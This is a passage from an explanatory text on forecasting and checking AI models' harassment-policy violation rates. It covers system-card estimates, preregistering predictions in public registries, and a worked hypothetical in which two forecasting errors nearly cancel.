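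A revision can also make an individual forecast worse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published before the detailed study, estimated that 99.9534 per cent of the model's outputs would comply with the harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000 outputs. That estimate differed from the measured rate by a factor of 1.4, compared with 1.7 for the April forecast.

A team can keep its own record of a forecast, but an outside registry is more convincing. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) predicted a value of 0.435 ± 0.03 for a transition point in groups of communicating language models. Before collecting the data, the researchers saved the prediction and the criteria for judging it, along with the file's timestamp and a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. They acknowledge that these were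 local records. Williams and colleagues used the Open Science Framework, a public registry, so outsiders don't have to rely on the researchers' own record of the date.

Suppose the hypothetical team grades 100,000 real turns after the release. The model treats 25 per cent of users as novices and fails on 60 of their 25,000 turns. It fails on 9 of the 75,000 turns from users it treats as experts. The overall rate is 69 per 100,000, so the forecast of 67 has an error factor of only 1.03.

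This accuracy was partly luck, because two errors nearly cancelled. The team overestimated the share of novices, which made its forecast too high by a factor of 1.17, while its group rates made the forecast too low by a factor of 1.2. With the actual share of novices, the original group rates would have given a forecast of 57.5. The new novice rate, 240 per 100,000, is within the original interval of 122 to 309, so the team has no good evidence that the model now treats novices differently. For its next forecast, the team should keep the new counts and improve its estimate of who will use the model.
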